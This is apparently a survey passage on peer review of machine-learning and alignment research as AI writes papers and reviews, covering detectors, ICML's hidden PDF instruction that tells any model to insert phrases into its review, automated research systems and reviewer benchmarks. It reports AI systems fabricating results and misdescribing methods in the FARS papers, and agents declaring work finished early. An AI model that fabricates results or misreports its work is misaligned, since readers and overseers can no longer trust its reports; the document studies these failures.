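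So far the conferences have kept up by recruiting. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. The average submission got 3.9 reviews, the same as in 2025. AAAI nearly tripled its committee, to more than 28,000 people. Area chairs seem to be under more pressure. NeurIPS had 1,663 of them in 2025, which works out to 13 papers each. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes a load of 16 papers, which was its author's largest at any conference so far and hard to fit in.

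Recruiting so many people means that more of them are inexperienced. NeurIPS took on more first-time area chairs in 2025 and warned that its reviewers might not be qualified to judge new topics. ICLR later calculated that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer, so those papers increased the workload without supplying any reviewers. Alignment is probably among the harder areas to staff. The three conferences accepted about ten times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2023, by the LessWrong count described earlier, and the number of people with long experience of judging such work can't have grown that fast.

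### Inconsistency before AI

Conference review was unreliable well before language models could write reviews. In 2014, NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same sample of submissions, and the committees disagreed on about 25% of them. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

Because the conference accepts so few papers, those rates mean that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. If two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100 and disagree on 25, each has accepted about 12 that the other rejected. Committees that picked their 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37. If NeurIPS was as inconsistent in 2025 as in those experiments, a second committee would have rejected roughly 2,500 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted.

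Resubmission gives weak papers more chances to be accepted. If the decisions are independent, a weak paper with a 10% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 27% chance of getting into at least one of three. Readers of the accepted version usually don't know how many conferences rejected it first.

The conference records from 2025 and 2026 don't include a repeat of the two-committee experiment, so nobody can say how much AI has added to the inconsistency. Some of the recent trouble clearly has other causes. In 2025, NeurIPS relied less on reviewers' own choices of paper because groups of authors had colluded to review one another, and the automatic matching it used instead probably introduced errors. Its chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

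At ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and published the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organizers reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value, froze the discussions and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. They report that acceptance tracked reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is some reassurance about the area chairs, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were right.

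### Reviews written by language models

In November 2025, the computer scientist Graham Neubig offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan ICLR's submissions and reviews for AI-written text. He had received oddly verbose reviews that asked for unusual statistics. Max Spero, chief executive of Pangram, responded the next day, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. ICLR publishes its reviews, so Pangram could download all of the roughly 75,800 reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's EditLens tool classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

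Pangram sells the detector, but the finding has good support. Emi ran EditLens on the ICLR 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it flagged none as fully AI-generated. An independent study, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), also found heavy use a year earlier. It applied the word-frequency method Alpha to ICLR 2025 and found substantial AI text in 26.7% of reviews, nearly double the previous year's share, compared with 3.3% of papers. The study counted a review if Alpha attributed more than 15% of its text to a model, so the 26.7% includes a good deal of AI editing as well as fully generated reviews.

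The 2022 control can't show how reviewers produced the reviews that Pangram flagged. A reviewer might have read the paper closely, written rough notes and had a model turn them into prose. Emi argues that many reviewers let a model judge the paper, because reviews with more AI text had higher scores, and rewording alone shouldn't raise scores. But reviewers who are less sure of the subject may be more generous and more likely to ask a model for help.

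Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR, papers with little AI text scored 5.12 on average from reviewers who wrote without AI and 5.37 from reviewers who used it. For AI-assisted papers, the averages were 4.15 and 4.78. After controlling for quality, the researchers concluded that AI-assisted reviewers are kinder to weak papers in general, not to AI-assisted papers in particular, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak.

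When Sharma and colleagues had models write entire reviews, the scores were so close together that they hardly separated good papers from bad. People who used AI for their reviews were much less lenient than the models. Still, leniency toward weak papers is the most harmful kind of error in Bichler and Gopal's model of certification.

AI-written reviews also reduce the number of independent opinions. If ICLR's fully AI-generated reviews fell at random among papers with four reviews each, about 61% of papers got at least one and 20% got two or more. Two reviews from the same or similar models may share blind spots, and an area chair could take their agreement as confirmation.

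ICLR responded in November 2025 by promising to penalize reviewers who posted false claims or invented references. Penalties could include rejecting the reviewers' own papers. ICLR would use detectors only to decide which reviews to examine, and would act only where an area chair found concrete evidence. The organizers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both classed as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could treat that as one sign of poor quality, and ICLR said it would drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged. The retrospective does not report how many reviews this affected. It describes a similar procedure for false references, in which at least three people checked each flagged paper before the organizers rejected it. The new checks therefore created a lot of extra work.

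ICML tried a test that doesn't depend on writing style. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains that reviewers in 2026 worked under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. ICML didn't assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

The organizers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. Human readers couldn't see it, but it told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban but used a model in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A person checked each case. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even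 one false accusation at 0.0001.

ICML removed the 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review other submissions in return for having their own considered. The true number of violations must be higher, since the trick was public knowledge for most of the review period and only caught people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer with little change. It could also miss some of them, because most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time in tests, but not always. ICML rejected the papers because these reviewers had broken a promise, so the rejections are not evidence about the quality of the papers or the removed reviews.

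### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

Position papers, according to the NeurIPS call for them, argue for a view about what should be done, while other papers mainly report results. A lot of writing on alignment strategy and AI governance takes this form, and Ma's paper on epistemic pollution appeared in the NeurIPS 2026 position track. Referees can't check an argument by rerunning it, and if a model wrote the prose, they also can't easily tell whether the authors thought through each step or just left it in.

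The NeurIPS position paper track began in 2025, when it received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 it fully considered, according to NeurIPS. For 2026, the chairs required people to write the final text. Authors could use AI in their research, but could use it in writing only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and they had to declare what they had used. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), which the chairs published in June, describes the outcome.

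They used Pangram, the same commercial detector that Elazar and Antoniak ran on arXiv abstracts. It divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each one it rates at least 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. The paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that a model wrote every word. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%, up from 8.2% the year before. In the datasets and evaluations track, only 2.1% of the 2026 papers sampled scored 100%, but the share scoring at least 50% rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in a year. None of 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability, scored 50% or more.

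One long passage can contain a few AI-written sentences among human ones, so the chairs ran the detector again on passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. This version also misses more AI-written papers. Only seven of the ten position papers that ChatGPT wrote for the test scored 90% or higher.

The chairs also took a short passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in various ways. The detector flagged none of the permitted edits, and none of the passages in which the model had written a fifth or less. It did flag the uses that clearly broke the rule, such as generating a passage from a one-sentence plan. They then set these thresholds:

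| Detector score | Additional grounds | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejection |
| At least 80% | An author with several solo papers, or with another rejected paper | 79 | Rejection |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejection |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless authors prove compliance |

The chairs rejected 178 papers in total, normally without appeal, and requested evidence on 123 more, due by June 15. For each of these 123, authors had to supply a version history with a draft from before they used AI, a draft from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

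According to BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated*, one rejected author complained on Reddit, and commenters accused the chairs of circular reasoning, because they treated a high score as proof that an author's declaration was false, then used the false declaration to justify the rejection. The objection applies mainly to the 22 papers in the third row, and it seems right there. An author who truthfully declared no AI use could have a paper rejected at a score of 50%, while one who admitted to some use was safe below 80%, so if the detector was wrong about the first author, honesty made the outcome worse.

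BestHub also objects that the detector is closed and that its accuracy on the submissions is unknown, because nobody knows who wrote them. The statistics blog post *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* defends Pangram against similar attacks. It argues that the evidence that Pangram rarely errs on ordinary human writing, including writing by non-native speakers, is much stronger than the critics' examples. But the hard cases here are human drafts that a model has edited heavily. The chairs tested each kind of editing on only ten passages, too few to rule out an error rate as high as about one in four. Requiring the detector to flag 80% of a paper protects against occasional errors, but less so if an author had a model edit every paragraph in the same way.

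The chairs concede that an author could use AI responsibly by checking every line and letting the model only rephrase human ideas. They reply that readers can't see whether this happened, and that authors should have to show that it did. This is a reasonable way to protect reviewers' time, but a crude filter for what alignment researchers should believe, because it rejects sound arguments in AI-written prose and lets poor human-written ones through to the referees.

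### Trials of AI help for reviewers

AI may have increased reviewers' work, but it might also reduce it. The best evidence on AI assistance comes from Thakkar and colleagues, who ran a randomized trial at ICLR 2025. They divided the submissions into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of a paper's reviews were eligible for AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer posted an eligible review, five linked instances of a language model read it with the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer got the suggestions privately and could ignore them. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review.

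Of 44,831 reviews, 18,946 received feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of those, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% figure describes the cases where feedback worked best.

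The effect on decisions was small or absent. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Average scores didn't change significantly either. The system seldom pointed out misunderstandings of a paper, because its designers let it do so only when it could quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. It made reviews clearer, which helps authors, but the trial didn't test whether reviewers caught more errors.

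AAAI went further in 2026 and gave every one of the 22,977 papers in full review an official, clearly labeled AI review. Biswas and colleagues built a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticized its own draft before finishing. It did not score papers or replace any human reviewers. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

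The researchers then surveyed authors and committee members and got 5,834 responses, about 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and for making technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

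The survey relied on volunteers, had no control group, and measured opinions about reviews. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because a review without a score can't get a paper rejected. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, since authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough. AI reviews may be less helpful for alignment papers. Respondents valued help with technical errors, but whether an honesty test measures honesty is a question of judgment, and the reviews were poor at identifying which issues were important.

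Two experiments could give better answers, though neither has published results. In 2026, NeurIPS randomly assigned consenting reviewers to work on each paper without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs would assess the reviews without knowing under which condition each was written. ICML also randomly assigned some reviewers to one of its two policies, and its *LLM Policy* says the organizers will compare the outcomes.

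### Limits on submissions

Better tools for reviewers don't reduce the number of papers, so some conferences have begun to limit what authors can submit. ICML 2026 took action against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). ICLR 2027 allows each author at most 20 submissions, of which at most one can have no author who qualifies as a reviewer.

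The 20-paper limit will remove few papers directly, since fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded it in 2026. The limit on newcomers' papers should have more effect, since about 40% of the 2026 submissions without a qualified reviewer came from authors who had sent in several such papers. Those that reached full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the committee, but ICLR's organizers say many were excellent. They also admit that the rule could tempt experienced researchers to sell or give away their names as co-authors. Alignment has many newcomers from other fields, who may have published a lot, but never at a conference on ICLR's list.

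After review, ICLR also publishes every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names. The rule dates from the start of the conference's open reviewing, but the organizers think it is especially valuable now, because authors who ask someone to spend time on a paper should be willing to be publicly associated with it.

Public names put an author's reputation at risk even if the committee rejects the paper. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, effort used to keep weak papers away, and the risk to reputation may partly replace it. A conference could also require effort directly, for instance by requiring a video in which an author explains the work. ICLR's submissions still grew by 68% in 2026 with the public-names rule in force, though they might have grown more without it, and some of the increase may be good work that AI made possible.

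## Experiments with AI-written papers and automated reviewers

Researchers can't tell from conference records how many unsound papers are accepted, because nobody knows which papers are unsound. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors in papers, inventing results, or submitting papers they know an AI system wrote. Most of their experiments use machine-learning papers, and others use papers from physics, mathematics or psychology.

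### From an idea to a review score

The best-known automated paper-writing system is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. Its second version, introduced in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), no longer needs people to supply starting code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

A person gives the system a broad theme. One language model proposes ideas as short abstracts and searches a database of papers to drop ideas too close to existing work. Another model writes code for a first experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, the system records the error and may try to repair it. If the code runs, a model that can read images checks the plots. The system repeats this many times in parallel, building a tree of experiments, and a model picks the most promising branches to extend. The search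 has four stages: getting a prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. A model then writes the paper from the saved results, adds references and revises the text. The process takes from a few hours to more than 15.

Finally, an "Automated Reviewer" grades the paper. An OpenAI model writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines and combines them into a score and a decision, as an area chair would. Closely related OpenAI models also propose the ideas and choose which experiments to pursue, so the paper is graded by a model similar to those that helped produce it.

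Yamada and colleagues tested this reviewer on ICLR papers whose acceptance decisions were known. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for the human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Despite the equal averages, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers and rejected 17% of the accepted ones, whereas for the human committees the figures were 17% and 52%.

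Accepting bad papers does more harm to readers than rejecting good ones. If 30 of 100 submissions are good and these error rates apply, about 55% of the papers the human committee accepts are good, compared with 41% of those the Automated Reviewer accepts. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of papers came from different conferences and conference decisions are an unreliable guide to quality. Yamada and colleagues also report that The AI Scientist's papers improve when it uses newer language models. This is plausible, but they measured the improvement with the Automated Reviewer's scores.

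### The workshop test

To get an outside opinion, the team submitted three papers to a workshop on disappointing results in deep learning at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance.

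The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, more than twice the AI-written papers' success rate of one in three, but three papers are too few to show a real difference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking that the code ran and did what the idea required. Unselected papers would presumably have done worse.

The team's own researchers concluded that one paper was good enough for a workshop but none was for the main conference. They list the system's common faults as naive ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), independent evaluations of automated research systems found similar problems, such as experiments that failed to run, wrong numbers and hidden flaws in method. Ma takes the workshop result as a sign that checking papers has become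 the bottleneck.

### A stronger system in 2026

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a more capable system that their company, Analemma, ran in public. FARS has separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing, which share files. The planning agent breaks each study into an ordered list of tasks, because agents that receive a whole study at once tend to rush it and declare it finished too early. Another agent compares each experiment's plan with the original proposal. Before writing starts, an analysis agent links every central claim to the experiments that support it.

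FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Its developers suggested nine starting topics, none of them AI safety. The system still wrote 13 papers on AI safety and alignment, more than on any other topic outside those nine.

Volunteers recruited by the company wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers, using a scale from 0 to 10 on which 6 means acceptance. The papers averaged 3.23. Sixteen averaged 6, but only two of those were among the 95 papers with at least two reviews. Reviewers rated presentation higher than soundness or contribution, and 93% of the reviews criticized the experiments, most often for covering too few datasets or settings.

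Tang and colleagues also ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public automated tool. It gave FARS an average of 5.00 and three papers from AI Scientist-v2 an average of 2.40, which suggests real progress from AI Scientist-v2 to FARS. But it scored FARS about 1.8 points higher than human reviewers did, yet gave only 1.8% of the papers a score of 6 or more, compared with 11.4% for human reviewers. It therefore probably did little to separate the best papers from the rest.

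Human and automated reviewers sometimes give similar scores. In *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), which describes a system for bioinformatics, one human reviewer gave five AI-written papers an average of 7.0 out of 10, and the automated reviewer gave them 7.39. The human reviewer also noted fabricated or empty citations in the weaker papers, so a respectable score from either kind of reviewer doesn't mean a paper is free of serious faults.

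### Fabricated papers

In a harsher test, *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented results, without running any experiments. Three older OpenAI models reviewed the papers. The researchers used two acceptance thresholds, and set the stricter one so that the panel would accept real ICLR submissions at about the conference's own rate of 32%. A paper at the looser threshold had an estimated 50% chance of acceptance by people.

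| How the fabricated paper tried to persuade | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer questioned its integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements over earlier methods | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Comparisons only with convenient rivals | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polished, consistent presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
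| A proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five together | 52% | 69% | 52% |

The panel accepted invented papers at least as often as real ones, and about twice as often when the invented papers claimed very large improvements. Even when the model o3 raised an integrity concern, it gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, the range was 50% to 100%.

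Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication helped little. In a follow-up with 50 real and 50 invented papers, o3 flagged 82% of the invented ones but also 45% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than guessing. When the models had to check for fabrication as part of an ordinary review, the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold rose from 28% to 44%.

These models dated from 2025 and saw only the paper. Jiang and colleagues did not test human reviewers, who can also miss many errors. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors planted in a paper. A human reviewer who sees only a well-written manuscript might also have little reason to doubt invented data.

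### Biases of machine graders

Automated scores depend heavily on which model gives them. At Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for AI-written research, three models graded all 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6, with the same instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An author who could choose Gemini over GPT-5 as the grader would therefore gain almost two points on average. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.91 points and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only their positive results.

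Models may also prefer their own writing. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared how people and language models judged chatbot answers. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and an early Claude model's answers won about 25% more often when that model was the judge. The researchers had too little data to be sure of the cause. A related model may well have similar preferences because it learned from similar data. In the fabrication experiment, the author and all three reviewers were OpenAI models, which may have raised the acceptance rates. However, Sharma and colleagues found no special preference for AI-assisted papers in real conference reviews.

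There is stronger evidence that language-model judges favor longer answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues had a model answer the same questions briefly, normally and at length. A language-model judge preferred the brief answers to the normal ones only 22.9% of the time, and the long answers to the normal ones 64.3% of the time. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%, so evaluators can remove much of this bias if they know about it.

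The effect of confident style is harder to isolate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which rewriting a paper's rhetoric changed its automated scores although the reported content stayed the same. Wang and colleagues point out that such a change shows that the grader is sensitive to wording, but that the new wording may be clearer.

Selection makes all of these biases worse. Suppose a grader's scores vary randomly around a paper's true quality with a standard deviation of one point. Someone who writes ten equally good drafts and reports only the best score will overstate the quality by about 1.5 points on average. If the grader is also 1.8 points too generous, as in the FARS trial, a paper that people would score at 3 would receive a score above 6 on average. An automated system can select this way without anyone intending to cheat, because a model chooses among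 its experiments and drafts before the final grade.

*PaperClaw* (2026) presents a paper-writing system that its developers compared with other systems themselves. They had Claude score example papers from each system, and their own system ranked first. They sensibly hid the systems' names from Claude, but Claude could still respond to a system's style, and the developers had chosen which of their own papers to display.

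### Finding errors in papers

Language models are much better at finding a specific error than at giving a trustworthy overall score. They have also improved quickly. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29 real errors in equations and proofs, taken from 26 mathematics and computer science papers that were later corrected or retracted by their authors. In 2025 the best model found 21% of such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% with a single request. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and gives the difficult ones more computing time, found 90%.

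Some of this improvement comes from fairer grading, since the 2025 test required an exact match with the recorded error and the 2026 test accepted any equivalent description. The model may also have seen some of the retractions in its training data. Even so, the papers' authors had missed these errors at first.

Google also offered the tool to authors before the deadlines of ICML 2026 and STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, as did 12% of the 124 at STOC. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months and that forced them to change or add seven or eight pages. The respondents were volunteers, and only 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC said that the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. An author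 can dismiss a false criticism quickly, but a reader who doesn't know the work as well may need hours to do so.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent test of automated reviewers. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 new preprints, half in machine learning and half in astrophysics. The best system found 81% of the errors in machine learning and 71% in astrophysics, and the leading systems found more than half of even the subtle errors. In machine learning, the top scorer, GPT-5.5, caught 91% of the mathematical and numerical errors but only 58% of the errors where a paper misstated a source. Even that lower rate is useful, because reference audits miss such errors altogether.

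The share of errors found depended heavily on the model and the instructions. When the researchers asked only for a referee report on the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's result to 51%. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had scored the FARS papers, found 41% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Readers therefore can't judge a claim that an AI checked a paper unless the author names the model and the instructions.

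*ProReviewer* (2026) tested automated reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best reviewer, a small model trained for the task, mentioned 27% of the errors, and AI Scientist-v2's reviewer mentioned 21%. In some cases ProReviewer recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the final review. Weaker models and less suitable instructions probably explain these poor results.

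False alarms limit how useful automated reviewers are. For most systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly false. But 67% of the criticisms of mathematics in the machine-learning papers were false. Other models judged most of these cases, and a person checked the error detection on only one paper.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together found 93. Different models evidently miss different errors, so using several is worthwhile. But the eleven runs Litvak lists produced 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates, and nobody checked how many of the comments on anything besides the planted errors were right. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.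 For one, Litvak had deleted a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system produced a comment about whether they had.

### Comparing papers with their code

Some faults can't be detected from the paper alone. A human or AI author may describe one method but run another, or report a number that no experiment produced. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites audits of AI-run research whose accuracy was 53.7% when the auditor had only the manuscript and 81.5% when the auditor also had files from the research process.

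The FARS reviewers had such files and were told to check claims against them. They recorded formal integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers. Their 282 reviews contained 22 mentions of methods or baselines that did not match what the system had run and 21 mentions of fabricated results, even though FARS had its own checks to prevent both. These counts are probably too low, since volunteers are unlikely to have traced every number. One paper received scores of 6, 6 and 4, yet one of its reviewers looked at the files and reported integrity concerns that someone reading only the paper would have had no reason to suspect.

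### Answers that someone can check, and judgments

Models are now sometimes right where the experts who test them are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was right.

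The researchers found these errors because the model disagreed with the answer key. If the model and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have had reason to check. Some of the experts had also used AI to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes somewhat more likely. Still, when a strong model disagrees with a human author on calculations like these, there is now good reason to recheck the human's work.

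Research also requires judgment about which questions to ask and what results mean. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist must choose a theory, a good question and a way to make it precise before reaching a definite calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and the new problems they suggest dwell on uninteresting details. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify these impressions. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty, significance, missing controls and interpretation out of their benchmark because these generally have no agreed right answer. Yet such judgments matter a great deal to human reviewers. In the FARS trial, the overall rating correlated more strongly with the score for contribution (0.74) than with the score for presentation (0.45).

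Automated reviewers can still help by suggesting things for a person to consider. In the survey of ICML authors, 31% said they had run entirely new experiments because of the tool's comments. Someone who knows the field then has to decide whether each new experiment answers the objection.

An alignment report might state that a model passed an honesty test in 98% of cases and conclude that the model is honest. An automated reviewer with the data and code could recompute the 98%, find a bug in the scoring, or notice that the abstract gives a different figure. It would be much less reliable at judging whether the test measures honesty or only the model's ability to recognize a test. If the developers ran five tests and reported only the four that the model passed, the report might contain no false sentence. Litvak's results suggest that automated reviewers are weakest at catching this kind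 of omission. An expert who knows which tests developers usually run might ask about the missing one.

An expert's reading differs from the experiments in other ways too. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers of at most 20 pages, while a system card can run to more than a hundred. Planted errors also tend to contradict something else in the paper. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the altered text describes training and testing a model on the same data, while another section still describes separate sets. A mistaken assumption about how a model behaves could run through a whole report without creating any contradiction.

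Most of these experiments also produce a score, a decision or a count of errors. An alignment researcher reading a paper instead has to decide how far to change a belief, and may wait for a replication or ask a colleague first. The FARS trial comes closest to this kind of reading, because its reviewers chose papers in their own areas and could inspect the code, and 13 of the papers were about alignment. Analemma has published nearly all of the reviews, so other researchers could see how people in the field judged those 13.

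## Trials of AI agents as alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two trials in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code and trained models. Because a separate program scored the results, good writing helped the agents much less than it helps the author of a paper. In both trials Anthropic was reporting on its own product, since the agents ran on its model Claude, but it released the code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments.

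### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the first trial, which Anthropic published in April. The trial dealt with weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers imitate this by having a small model teach a larger one. In this trial, the student model was about eight times the size of its teacher and learned to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. It learned from the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and the aim was for it to become much better than the teacher.

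The score, "performance gap recovered", is

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the performance of the same student after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

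The comparison favors the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112. The agents could also invent new methods. They could submit as many predictions as they liked for scoring, so they in effect chose methods by their test results, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, although selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

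Most of the methods were fairly easy to understand. One that scored 0.78 estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's first guess agrees. It adjusts the labels accordingly, trains the student on them, and uses the trained student to adjust them again. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have.

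To test whether the methods worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two of them to checking math answers and computer code. They could change the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

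A test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. With Anthropic's own training system, one method improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. The researchers suspect they extracted the model's initial guesses too crudely. The summary describes this method as the agents' "most effective", but the full report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the best method had failed, when the researchers had tested a weaker one.

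### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a broader trial covering ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks and invented facts. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents knew which benchmarks would count but never saw the test questions, and they could not train the model to copy a stronger one.

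Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the method closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall.

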